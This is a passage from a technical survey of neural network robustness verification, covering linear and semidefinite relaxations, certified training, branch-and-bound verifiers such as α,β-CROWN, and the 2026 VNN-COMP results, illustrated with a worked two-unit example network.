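A linear relaxation keeps track of shared inputs by bounding each unit with linear functions instead of fixed numbers. Suppose a pre-activation z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, ReLU(z) is simply z, and if u is at most 0, it is 0. Only an undecided unit, whose pre-activation can take either sign, needs an approximation:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

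The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin with a slope that the verifier can set. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) gives the same lines but misprints u − l as u + l in the denominator.

At ε = 1 the upper lines for the example network are 0.375z1 + 0.9375 and 0.625z2 + 0.9375. Both output weights are negative, so replacing the ReLUs with their upper lines can only lower the score:

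f(x) ≥ 3 − 2(0.375z1 + 0.9375) − (0.625z2 + 0.9375) = 0.1875 − 0.75z1 − 0.625z2.

Now we substitute z1 = x1 + x2 − 0.5 and z2 = x1 − x2 + 0.5 to get a function of the input:

f(x) ≥ 0.25 − 1.375x1 − 0.125x2.

The right-hand side is a linear score, so the dual norm gives its exact minimum over the ball. Its weights have 1-norm 1.5, so the bound is 0.25 − 1.5 = −1.25. This is tighter than the interval bound of −2.5 but still below the true minimum of −0.5.

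At ε = 0.7 the same steps give f(x) ≥ 1.15 − 1.321x1 + 0.036x2. The minimum of this bound is 1.15 − 0.7 × 1.357 = 0.2, so the relaxation certifies the prediction. For this network, intervals certify budgets below 0.583 and the linear relaxation those below 0.75, while the true radius is 0.875.

The procedure works for any number of layers. Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, write it as a recursion that starts at the output. At each ReLU layer, it replaces units that have positive coefficients with their lower lines and units that have negative coefficients with their upper lines. It then substitutes the weights of the layer before. On reaching the input it has a linear function with weights A and constant c that is never above the score anywhere in the ball. Hölder's inequality turns this into the certified bound

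A·x + c − ε‖A‖_q.

This last step is exact for the linear function, so all the looseness comes from the lines. With several classes, the recursion starts from the difference between two rows of output weights, which avoids the error introduced by bounding each class's score separately.

In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) minimise the linear function one input at a time, over a box with sides of any length. Pixel limits are therefore no harder to handle here than for a linear classifier under the ∞-norm.

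The lines depend on l and u, so a verifier needs these bounds for every hidden unit before it can bound the score. It can find them by running the backward substitution from each hidden layer in turn, but the computation grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. A variant called CROWN-IBP needs less computation because it uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and substitutes backward only once, from the output. Song and colleagues warn that numerical errors accumulate during the recursion and can change the sign of a bound close to zero, which would make the certificate unsound.

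### Choosing the lower slope

The lower bound on the example network uses only the upper lines. Lower lines matter if we want to know how high the score can go, or if more layers follow. For any slopes α1 and α2 between 0 and 1,

f(x) ≤ 3 − 2α1z1 − α2z2.

At ε = 1 the true maximum is 3. CROWN, a widely used verifier based on backward substitution, can give each lower line the same slope as the upper one. Here those slopes are 0.375 and 0.625, and the upper bound on the score is about 4.56. Another common rule minimises the area between the two lines by setting the lower slope to 1 if u is larger than −l, and to 0 otherwise. Here the slopes are 0 and 1, and the bound is 4.5. Setting both lower slopes to 0 gives a bound of exactly 3.

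No fixed rule is best for every network, because a good slope for one unit depends on how later layers use its output. α-CROWN therefore optimizes the slopes by gradient descent. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the optimization can stop at any time. In the example, α-CROWN would lower both slopes to 0.

### The triangle relaxation and its dual network

A verifier can use two lower lines at once. An undecided ReLU's output is at least 0, at least z and no higher than the upper line. These constraints form a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. Minimising the score subject to one triangle for each undecided unit is a linear programme. With the ranges l and u fixed, no other convex relaxation that treats each unit separately can give a better bound. But general-purpose solvers are slow on programmes with a variable for every unit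 of a large network.

Every linear programme has a dual, a maximisation problem in which any permitted solution gives a lower bound on the original minimum. In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter show that the dual of the triangle programme is a kind of network, closely resembling the one that backpropagation uses to compute gradients from the output back to the input.

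In the example, ordinary backpropagation at the origin multiplies the output weights, −2 and −1, by the ReLU slopes there, 0 and 1, and then by the first-layer weights to get the gradient, (−1, 1). The dual network instead uses the upper lines' slopes, 0.375 and 0.625, which gives −0.75 and −0.625. Multiplying these by the first-layer weights gives (−1.375, −0.125), the coefficients of the linear bound at ε = 1. The constant in that bound comes from the lines' intercepts.

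The dual network's free parameters correspond to the lower slopes. Backward substitution therefore quickly finds feasible solutions to the dual problem, and with the best slopes it reaches the optimum of the triangle programme. Wong and Kolter stress that any setting of the free parameters gives a valid bound, so the dual doesn't have to be solved exactly.

### The limit of treating each unit separately

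In the example at ε = 1, the optimum of the triangle programme is also −1.25, so choosing other slopes cannot tighten the bound. The relaxed minimum is at (1, 1), where the second unit outputs 0.5 but its triangle allows 1.25.

In 2019 Hadi Salman and colleagues tested whether this kind of error matters in trained networks. They used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the exact optimum of the triangle relaxation for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The optimum did little to close the gap between the bounds from faster methods and the results of PGD attacks. Most of the looseness therefore came from the relaxation itself, and a better solver could not remove it. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

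The barrier also restricts which functions a network can compute with exact bounds. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that the triangle relaxation is exact for suitable networks that compute convex piecewise linear functions of one variable. However, no ReLU network that computes the maximum of x1 and x2 for inputs between 0 and 1 has exact triangle bounds.

In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) consider the network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), which outputs the larger of its two inputs. For inputs between 0 and 1, the maximum output is 1. The pre-activation x1 − x2 ranges from −1 to 1, so the upper side of the triangle relaxation of the ReLU is 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.5. Adding x2 gives an upper bound on the output of 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 0.5, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1.

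### Constraints on several units

A multi-neuron relaxation adds constraints that link units to one another. For the maximum function, it is enough to add ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which holds for all inputs between 0 and 1. Adding x2 to both sides gives the exact upper bound of 1.

In the example network at ε = 1, every input in the ball satisfies

2·ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) ≤ 3.5.

This single constraint gives the exact worst-case score of 3 − 3.5 = −0.5. But finding the number 3.5 is the original verification problem in another form. Multi-neuron methods are useful in practice when they find good constraints for small groups of units with less computation than solving the whole problem requires.

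Computing such constraints for every unit is slow, so Shmuel and Katz apply them only to a small subset of units and use single-unit lines for the rest. They pick the subset with heuristics that other verifiers use to decide which undecided unit to split into cases. They added the method to Marabou, an established verifier, and tested it on fully connected networks for handwritten digits. The new version solved 49% more problems than the basic one and reduced running time by 17%. These networks are small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would work on large image models.

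Mao and colleagues prove that the barrier remains even with the tightest possible convex relaxation of each layer, one that treats all the units in the layer together. In one of their examples, the first hidden layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the midpoint, (1, 1), which every convex set containing those two points must include. The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1| from the layer's outputs u1 and u2. This is at least 1 for every output the layer can produce, but it is 0 at (1, 1), so the relaxation's lower bound is at most 0. Scaling up the final weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

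Relaxing several layers together does not solve the problem in general. If a method relaxes any fixed fraction of the layers at once, short of all of them, Mao and colleagues can separate the two halves of the counterexample with extra layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, until the halves are too far apart for the method to treat together. The proofs, checked by computer in the language Lean, also cover networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. Mao and colleagues propose calling the limit a "universal convex barrier" because it is not specific to single-unit relaxations.

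They also prove that for every continuous piecewise linear function, some network computes it in a form that the tightest single-layer relaxation bounds exactly. Single-unit relaxations cannot do this for every such function. The construction isn't a practical shortcut, because it clips the network's output to its true range and so requires knowing the exact bounds in advance. The negative theorem proves that for every fixed relaxation there are some networks that the relaxation bounds poorly, but it doesn't prove that trained networks resemble them.

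### Semidefinite relaxations

Another way to link units is to use quadratic constraints. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes a ReLU with output a and pre-activation z by the conditions

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0.

These constraints force a to equal the larger of 0 and z. An input between l and u satisfies the quadratic constraint (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0. The description is exact, but the products make the problem non-convex.

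As with maximum cut, the semidefinite relaxation replaces numbers with vectors, so every product becomes an inner product. The inner products form a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and the problem becomes a semidefinite programme. The matrix has an entry for every pair of units and inputs, so, unlike a set of separate triangles, it limits how closely two units can approach their extremes at the same time.

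Solving this programme for the example network gives bounds close to the true values:

| Method | Lower bound at ε = 0.7 | Lower bound at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.7 | −2.5 |
| Linear relaxation (triangles) | 0.2 | −1.25 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | about 0.65 | about −0.55 |
| True worst case | 0.7 | −0.5 |

The matrix grows quickly with the size of the network. It has a row and a column for every input and hidden unit, so a network with 10,000 inputs and hidden units in total needs about 100 million entries.

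*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) proposes a compromise. It includes products only for selected pairs of variables and bounds each product with linear constraints. It requires only some two-by-two blocks of the matrix, rather than the whole matrix, to have no negative eigenvalues, which is a much easier condition to handle. It also saves time by verifying in stages. A fast method first tests the margin against every rival class, and a tighter, slower method then tests only the margins that the first fails to certify. The final certified accuracy is the same as if the slowest method had tested every margin.

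### Training against the bound

Tighter relaxations still leave most ordinarily trained networks uncertified, and adversarial training alone does not make networks easy to verify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network against PGD attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255 in the ∞-norm. The network correctly classified 78.16% of clean test images and 41.62% under attack. A strong verifier, given up to ten minutes per image, certified none of the first 500 images. Many of them may be safe, but current methods cannot prove it.

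Certified training makes the network easier to verify. For each training image, it computes a lower bound on the margin against every rival class. Putting these bounds into the loss gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which gradient descent minimises instead of the clean loss. This upper bound falls when the network becomes more robust or when the margin bounds become tighter.

Wong and Kolter used their dual network in this way to train a small convolutional classifier of handwritten digits with a provable error rate below 8.4% for ∞-norm perturbations of up to 0.1. They contrast this with a semidefinite method from the same period, which was limited to one hidden layer and guaranteed an error rate of 35%. By 2026 the guaranteed error for perturbations of this size was below 1.5%, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón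 and Sharma, 2026).

Interval bounds soon became the usual choice for larger networks. At the start of training, they are so wide that the loss computed from them is of little use. Training therefore usually begins with the loss on unperturbed inputs and a perturbation budget of zero, then raises the budget gradually. The earliest version of IBP training needed hundreds of passes through the data for this stage. Later work shortened it with better initial weights and extra penalties that keep the intervals from growing at every layer.

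### Why loose bounds can train better networks

Intervals give the loosest bounds in common use. Yet researchers have repeatedly found that training with them often gives higher certified accuracy than training with tighter linear relaxations, even when a much stronger verifier tests the finished networks.

One explanation for the problem, which Melis and colleagues cite from work by Jovanović and others, is that discontinuities in the tighter bounds make optimisation harder. The rule that chooses a lower slope of 0 or 1 can create such a discontinuity. If a pre-activation ranges from −1.01 to 1, the rule picks slope 0, and the lower line stays at 0. If a small change in the weights shifts the range to −1 to 1.01, the rule picks slope 1, and the lower line falls to −1 at one end. A tiny training step can therefore make the loss jump. Interval bounds avoid this because they change continuously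 with the weights.

A second explanation is that interval training changes the network until the intervals are no longer very loose. Melis and colleagues cite evidence that training with intervals makes their bounds fit the network more closely, while training with other relaxations does not have this effect. In the example network, the bound is loose because increasing x2 raises one unit's pre-activation and lowers the other's. If the second pre-activation were x1 + x2 + 0.5, both units would reach their highest outputs at (1, 1), and intervals would give the exact worst case. Training can favour weights like these, but this limits the functions the network can learn, which lowers clean accuracy.

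Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true. But part of the apparent advantage of intervals came from poor tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned the training settings of several methods automatically, with the same search budget for each. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 2/255, the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds then gave 60.94% certified and 76.33% clean accuracy, compared with 55.99% and 69.18% for plain intervals. At 8/255, plain intervals still had slightly higher certified accuracy, at 35.35% against 34.41%. The best CROWN-IBP settings at 8/255 moved almost entirely to interval bounds by the end of training, while those at 2/255 kept more of the tighter bound.

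Mao and colleagues suggest that training with multi-neuron relaxations might work even better, because they give exact bounds for more functions. However, their theorem only establishes which networks exist, and experience with linear relaxations shows that gradient descent may fail to find them.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

The loss at an attack point underestimates the worst-case loss, and the loss from interval bounds overestimates it, so recent methods train on a loss between the two. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses, while CC-IBP takes a weighted average of the margins and then computes the loss. SABR runs an attack and then propagates intervals from a small box around the point it finds, instead of from the whole perturbation ball.

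None of these mixed losses is a sound upper bound on the worst-case loss, but this does not affect the final certificates because a sound verifier tests the network after training. Giving the interval term less weight usually raises clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, Melis and colleagues found that lowering the weight also raised certified accuracy at first, but below a certain weight certified accuracy fell sharply.

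The two newest methods add a teacher, an adversarially trained network that is accurate but hard to certify. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to match the teacher's internal features, while AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, trains it to match the teacher's class probabilities on attacked images. Both keep an interval term so that the new network can still be verified.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

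The table compares these methods with older ones under ∞-norm attacks on CIFAR-10. CTBench is a 2025 benchmark that retrained earlier methods in a common framework. All the networks use ReLUs except SortNet, which comes from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) and is designed to limit how fast its scores can change.

| Method | Certified at 2/255 | Clean | Certified at 8/255 | Clean |
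|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT (2026) | 65.08% | 79.21% | 35.84% | 53.69% |
| CC-Dist (2026), mean of six runs | 64.43% | 81.59% | 35.05% | 55.18% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned by Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) | 64.54% | 79.87% | 35.27% | 54.18% |
| MTL-IBP in CTBench (2025) | 64.41% | 78.82% | 35.41% | 54.28% |
| Plain IBP, retuned by Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) | 55.99% | 69.18% | 35.35% | 50.98% |
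| SortNet (2022) | 56.94% | 67.72% | 40.39% | 54.84% |

Certification lowers clean accuracy considerably. De Palma's adversarially trained teachers, which have the same architecture as the certified networks, reached 88.23% clean accuracy at 2/255 and 78.16% at 8/255. The certified networks scored about 7 percentage points lower at 2/255 and 23 points lower at 8/255. The gap at 8/255 is about twice as large when measured against the best ordinary classifiers, which exceed 99%.

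Small differences between rows mean little, because Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos found standard deviations of up to 0.5 percentage points when they repeated the same training with different random seeds. At 8/255 all the ReLU networks in the table are within 0.8 points of one another in certified accuracy, so plain intervals still certify about as many images as any later method, though with lower clean accuracy. At 2/255 the improvement over plain intervals is large.

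Results also depend on who runs the method. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist in the CTBench framework with a different teacher, it certified 59.80% at 2/255, almost five points below De Palma's figure. They acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

Most published figures are probably also too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose training settings based on results on the test images. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos did the same to keep their results comparable, but then repeated the CIFAR-10 search using separate validation images. The resulting networks were worse in almost every comparison, and Kaulen et al. conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well the methods generalise.

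The certified figures for the ReLU networks come from verifiers that use relaxations and also split undecided units into cases. For the original MTL-IBP network, relaxations alone certified 51.35% of images at 2/255, and splitting raised this to 63.24%. At 8/255, splitting added less than one percentage point.

At the larger budget of 8/255, CC-Dist networks classify 36.40% of images correctly under a strong set of attacks and have a certified accuracy of 35.05%. Their true robust accuracy lies between these figures, so a better verifier could raise their certified accuracy by at most 1.35 points. Larger gains require networks that are actually more robust. Such networks seem to exist, since the best attack-tested accuracy at this budget is 74%, according to Brau and colleagues. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations in this setting, given that SortNet, which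 is four years older, has a certified accuracy of 40.39%.

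## Solving for the exact worst case in trained networks

A relaxation lets an undecided ReLU behave as if it were partly on and partly off. Complete verifiers remove the resulting error by treating the on and off cases separately, for as many units as the proof requires. Most of the research tries to reduce the time this takes.

### One yes-or-no variable per undecided unit

Suppose a unit has output y and a pre-activation z between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake, in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe the unit exactly with a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four linear constraints:

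y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z, so y equals z and z cannot be negative. If a = 0, the third becomes y ≤ 0, so y is 0 and z cannot be positive.

With a 1-norm or ∞-norm budget, every other part of the problem is linear too, so the problem is a mixed-integer linear programme, which general-purpose solvers accept. For the example network at ε = 1, the solver minimises 3 − 2y1 − y2 with two yes-or-no variables. The minimum is −0.5, at the input (1, 1) with both variables equal to 1.

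Only undecided units need a yes-or-no variable. In the example network, neither unit can switch at a budget of 0.25 or less, so the problem is an ordinary linear programme. Tighter limits can remove variables, and each one removed can halve the number of cases.

Tight limits also help with the variables that remain. A solver begins by letting each a take any value from 0 to 1. Eliminating a from the last two constraints then gives y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper side of the triangle relaxation. At ε = 1 the solver therefore starts from the lower bound of −1.25 found earlier. If we had used −100 and 100 as the limits for both units, the final answer would be the same, but the starting bound would be −148.75, and the solver would need much more computation to close the gap.

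### Branch and bound on the example network

Integer-programming solvers and specialised verifiers both use branch and bound. They compute a relaxed lower bound on the score and stop if it is positive. Otherwise, they pick an undecided unit, split the problem into one case where the unit is off and one where it is on, and compute a new bound for each. They discard every case with a positive bound and split the rest again.

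At ε = 1 the search on the example network goes as follows.

| Case | Range of z2 | Lower bound on the score | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | −1.5 to 2.5 | −1.25 | Split the first unit |
| First unit off | −1.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 | Discard |
| First unit on | −1 to 2 | −1.0 | Split the second unit |
| First on, second off | −1 to 0 | 1 | Discard |
| Both on | 0 to 2 | −0.5 | Exact, at (1, 1) |

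The first split raises the overall bound from −1.25 to −1.0, and the second raises it to the exact value of −0.5. The case with the first unit off is never split again, so the search ends with three cases instead of the network's four linear pieces. On a large network, nearly all the reduction in work comes from discarding cases early in this way.

The verifier must recompute the range of z2 after the split. When the first unit is on, x1 + x2 is at least 0.5, which rules out the inputs where z2 is most extreme. If the verifier kept the old range of −1.5 to 2.5, the bound for this case would still be −1.25, no tighter than before the split.

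The prediction is unsafe at ε = 1, so the search ends with a counterexample. For smaller budgets, the linear relaxation alone proves the prediction safe below 0.75. One split extends this to 0.8, and two splits extend it to 0.875, the true robust radius.

The method is complete because once every unit is fixed, the score is linear and the relaxation is exact. But K undecided units can produce up to 2^K cases, so practical verifiers postpone branching as long as they can. Li and colleagues describe the usual order in α,β-CROWN, a verifier built on the linear bounds of CROWN. It first runs a PGD attack, which may find a counterexample immediately, then computes bounds once, and branches only if both steps are inconclusive.

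### What to split, and how far to jump

A verifier can split the input ball instead of the units. Each half is a smaller box, so the units' ranges shrink and their relaxations get tighter. Li and colleagues describe a rule for choosing which input to split. The verifier multiplies the absolute value of each input's coefficient in the linear lower bound by the width of that input's range, then splits the input with the largest product.

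The linear bound for the example network at ε = 1 is 0.25 − 1.375x1 − 0.125x2. Multiplying the size of each coefficient by the width of its input's range gives 2.75 for x1 and 0.25 for x2. Halving the range of x1 raises the overall bound to −0.83, while halving the range of x2 raises it only to −1.0. Input splitting works well with a handful of inputs but is infeasible for an image if every pixel matters, since halving each of 3,072 ranges once produces 2^3,072 boxes.

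When the verifier splits units, the bound usually rises with each step down the tree of cases. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, tested this for α,β-CROWN on five image classifiers and found that between 96.6% and 99.9% of steps did not lower the bound. The bound can fall because α,β-CROWN searches for a new lower slope for each ReLU after every split, and the new relaxation may not fit entirely inside the old one.

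Ren and colleagues search each path like a sorted list, because the bounds along it are almost sorted. They fix several units at once, jumping further each time until a case is certified, then use bisection to find the first certified case on the path. They look for the first one because cases nearer the top of the tree cover more inputs. A second version predicts where the bound will turn positive from how fast it is rising. On 500 problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10, their methods reduced the average verification time by 17% to 30%.

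### Split constraints as multipliers

The last step of fast bound propagation, the dual-norm formula, no longer applies directly after a split, because the permitted inputs are then only the part of the ball where a given unit is on, or only the part where it is off. A linear-programming solver could handle the extra constraint, but calling one for every case would be slow.

β-CROWN instead moves the constraint into the function. Consider the case with the first unit on and the second off, where the score is 4 − 2x1 − 2x2. If we ignore the constraint z2 ≤ 0, the minimum over the ball is 4 − 4 = 0, which is just too low to discard the case. Now we choose a number β ≥ 0 and add βz2 to the score. Wherever z2 ≤ 0 this can only lower the score, so a lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on the score in this case. Substituting z2 = x1 − x2 + 0.5 gives

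4 + 0.5β − (2 − β)x1 − (2 + β)x2,

and the dual-norm formula applies again. With β = 1 the minimum is 0.5. With β = 2 it is 5 − 4 = 1, the exact minimum for this case.

For a unit that is on, the verifier subtracts βz instead. In a deep network, it adds or subtracts the term when the backward substitution reaches the unit's layer. Each split unit has its own multiplier, and any non-negative value gives a sound bound. The verifier can therefore improve the multipliers and the ReLU slopes together by gradient ascent and stop at any time.

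The whole calculation consists of the kind of matrix operations used to train networks. According to Li and colleagues, a graphics processor (GPU) can bound tens of thousands of input boxes at once, whereas methods based on general-purpose integer solvers make little use of GPUs. α,β-CROWN still uses the mixed-integer encoding for some smaller networks, with its own bounds as the limits l and u.

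### Cutting planes and clipping

In the search at ε = 1, the first relaxed solution sets the second unit's variable to 0.5, which corresponds to no real state of the network. A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that excludes such fractional solutions without excluding any counterexample.

Branches that the verifier has already certified are one source of cutting planes. Suppose it has certified the case in which units 3 and 7 are on and unit 9 is off. No counterexample can have all three states at once, so every counterexample satisfies

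a3 + a7 + (1 − a9) ≤ 2.

This also rules out a relaxed solution in which each of the three terms is 0.9. The verifier can apply this constraint everywhere in the tree, with its own multiplier, whereas a split affects only the cases below it. α,β-CROWN includes two cutting-plane methods: GCP-CROWN, which handles general cuts, and BICCOS, which infers them from the branches. NeuralSAT, another verifier, from George Mason University, uses a related technique from programs that solve logical formulas. It learns from failed combinations of unit states so that it does not explore them again.

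Clip-and-Verify, which the α,β-CROWN team added in 2025, discards parts of the input region instead. The first linear bound in the example, 0.25 − 1.375x1 − 0.125x2, is positive wherever x1 is below 1/11. Any counterexample must therefore have x1 ≥ 1/11, so the verifier can shrink the box to that part and recompute the ranges of both units. This raises the bound from −1.25 to −0.78 without any splitting.

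Clipping also helps after a split. If the first unit is on, x1 + x2 ≥ 0.5, and since neither input exceeds 1, neither can be below −0.5. Plain interval arithmetic on this smaller box gives the range of −1 to 2 for z2 that made the first split useful. The α,β-CROWN team reports in the competition paper by Kaulen and colleagues that clipping reduced both the problem size and the total running time by more than half in one application, proving that neural controllers are stable.

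### Aircraft advisories, from days to seconds

The standard test for complete verifiers is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks used to advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score.

The benchmark has ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 instances. Each property requires the scores to satisfy a condition for every input in a box. The boxes can cover a wide range of flight situations, so checking a property often involves a larger range of inputs than checking whether a label stays the same under a small perturbation.

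When Katz and colleagues introduced the properties with their verifier Reluplex in 2017, solving times ranged from seconds to days, and some instances did not finish. The 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, allowed about two minutes per instance. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 instances, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47.

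Most instances now take seconds. On the first 45, all of which are provable, the French verifier PyRAT took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds each. NNV, an academic tool that runs mostly on ordinary processors, took 19 to 98 seconds on all but one of them. Better hardware accounts for some of the progress since 2017, but the methods have also changed. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, which makes it ideal for splitting the input box, so progress on it is weak evidence of progress on images.

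### The competition results

The VNN-COMP organisers run every tool themselves, on rented cloud machines of equal cost. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for running out of time, and −150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points so the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, which stops benchmarks with many instances from dominating the total.

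The 2026 competition took place in Lisbon in July. Its main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, compared with 16 benchmarks in 2025.

| Tool | 2026 score (of 2,400) | 2026 instances solved | 2026 wrong answers or invalid counterexamples | 2025 score (of 1,600) | 2025 instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 | 1566.9 | 2,575 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 | did not enter | |
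| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 | 1228.4 | 2,092 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 | 1430.2 | 2,437 |

α,β-CROWN won both years. Its single error in 2026 was expensive. On SoundnessBench, which hides counterexamples that attacks have trouble finding, it solved 59 of 60 instances and Vibecheck only 53, but the penalty for the remaining one put it behind Vibecheck.

Vibecheck came second in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Vibecheck combines known techniques, including bound propagation, integer programming and a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver.

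Another newcomer, SuperSimple, provides a baseline for measuring how much branching contributes. It runs a PGD attack and then computes the linear bounds of CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching. It solved 1,551 instances (46%), including 149 of 150 on a malware-detection benchmark. On the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, it proved no instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The benchmark's design explains part of this gap, since it excludes images that plain CROWN can certify.

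Scores from different years are not comparable because the benchmarks change. Participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed at least seven of the 24 in 2026. This probably doesn't explain the team's win, because its lead is broad, but the benchmarks are not a neutral sample of practical problems.

Several benchmarks remain hard:

- **Certified training.** This new benchmark uses six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of its 60 instances, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.
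- **Traffic signs.** These networks round many of their internal values to 1 or −1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, but no tool proved that any instance was safe.
- **Vision transformers.** α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 instances and Vibecheck 111.

On the transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, far more than any other tool. This result needs independent confirmation because the benchmark's designers removed inputs for which a strong attack had found a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining inputs may not reveal unsound verifiers. A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks, although this does not show that its transformer results are wrong.

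### Counterexamples that do not replay

When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it. The organisers run the network on that input and check the output. This test failed in 2025 because some counterexamples unexpectedly violated the property on one machine but not on another.

Rounding can change whether an input counts as a counterexample, and it also makes some computed certificates for linear classifiers unsound. Computing a network's output involves long sums, and different hardware may add the terms in a different order. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each result is rounded back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.00 + 0.008, which rounds to 1.01. If a score is close enough to the threshold, such a difference moves it to the other side.

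Kaulen and colleagues published two rankings for 2025. One required counterexamples to show an exact violation on the organisers' machine, and the other allowed an error of one millionth. The top three tools ranked the same in both, but the verifiers NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth. The penalties changed much more. SobolBox, which relies on sampling and can report unsound proofs, had 55 wrong answers under the exact rule and 437 under the tolerant one, because the tolerant rule accepted more of its rivals' counterexamples.

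A tolerance also changes the property being checked. As Ladner and colleagues explain, a property can be true as stated but false once its limits are relaxed slightly, so a proof and a counterexample for the same instance could both count as correct.

The 2026 rules therefore distinguish counterexamples that violate the property exactly from those that do so only within a tolerance of 0.0001. In both cases, the input must satisfy the stated limits exactly, and the organisers compute the output with fixed software versions on an ordinary processor. Both kinds earn points for the tool that found them, but only an exact violation refutes other tools' claims of a proof and makes those tools lose points.

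This makes the results reproducible but doesn't establish which answer is mathematically right, because the reference calculation also rounds. Rounding can also invalidate proofs, since most of the theory assumes exact arithmetic. PyRAT's developers, for example, promise protection against rounding errors only when their tool runs on an ordinary processor. The organisers eventually aim to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

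### How large a network can be

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. In 2026, α,β-CROWN certified all 18 VGG-16 instances but did far worse on vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
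| Image generators (cGAN) | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters determines how long one round of bounds takes, while the number of rounds depends on how many units are undecided and how much each one affects the score. The lattice networks and image generators have so few inputs that a verifier can split the input box directly. Some of the VGG-16 instances allow changes to only one pixel, which probably leaves most units decided, so the 18 successes do not show that a complete verifier could handle VGG-16 at the perturbation budgets researchers use for CIFAR-10. Transformers are difficult for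 a different reason, because they contain products and other smooth functions that do not become linear after a finite number of splits.

The solved shares are not directly comparable, since the designers of the last three benchmarks removed many of the easy instances. A benchmark called Relusplitter gives cleaner evidence about undecided units. It rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function with more of them. For example, if a unit is always on, its output z equals

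c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z)

for any number c. Choosing c inside the range of z replaces one decided unit with two undecided ones. The function and the true worst case stay the same, but the relaxation becomes looser and the verifier has more to split.

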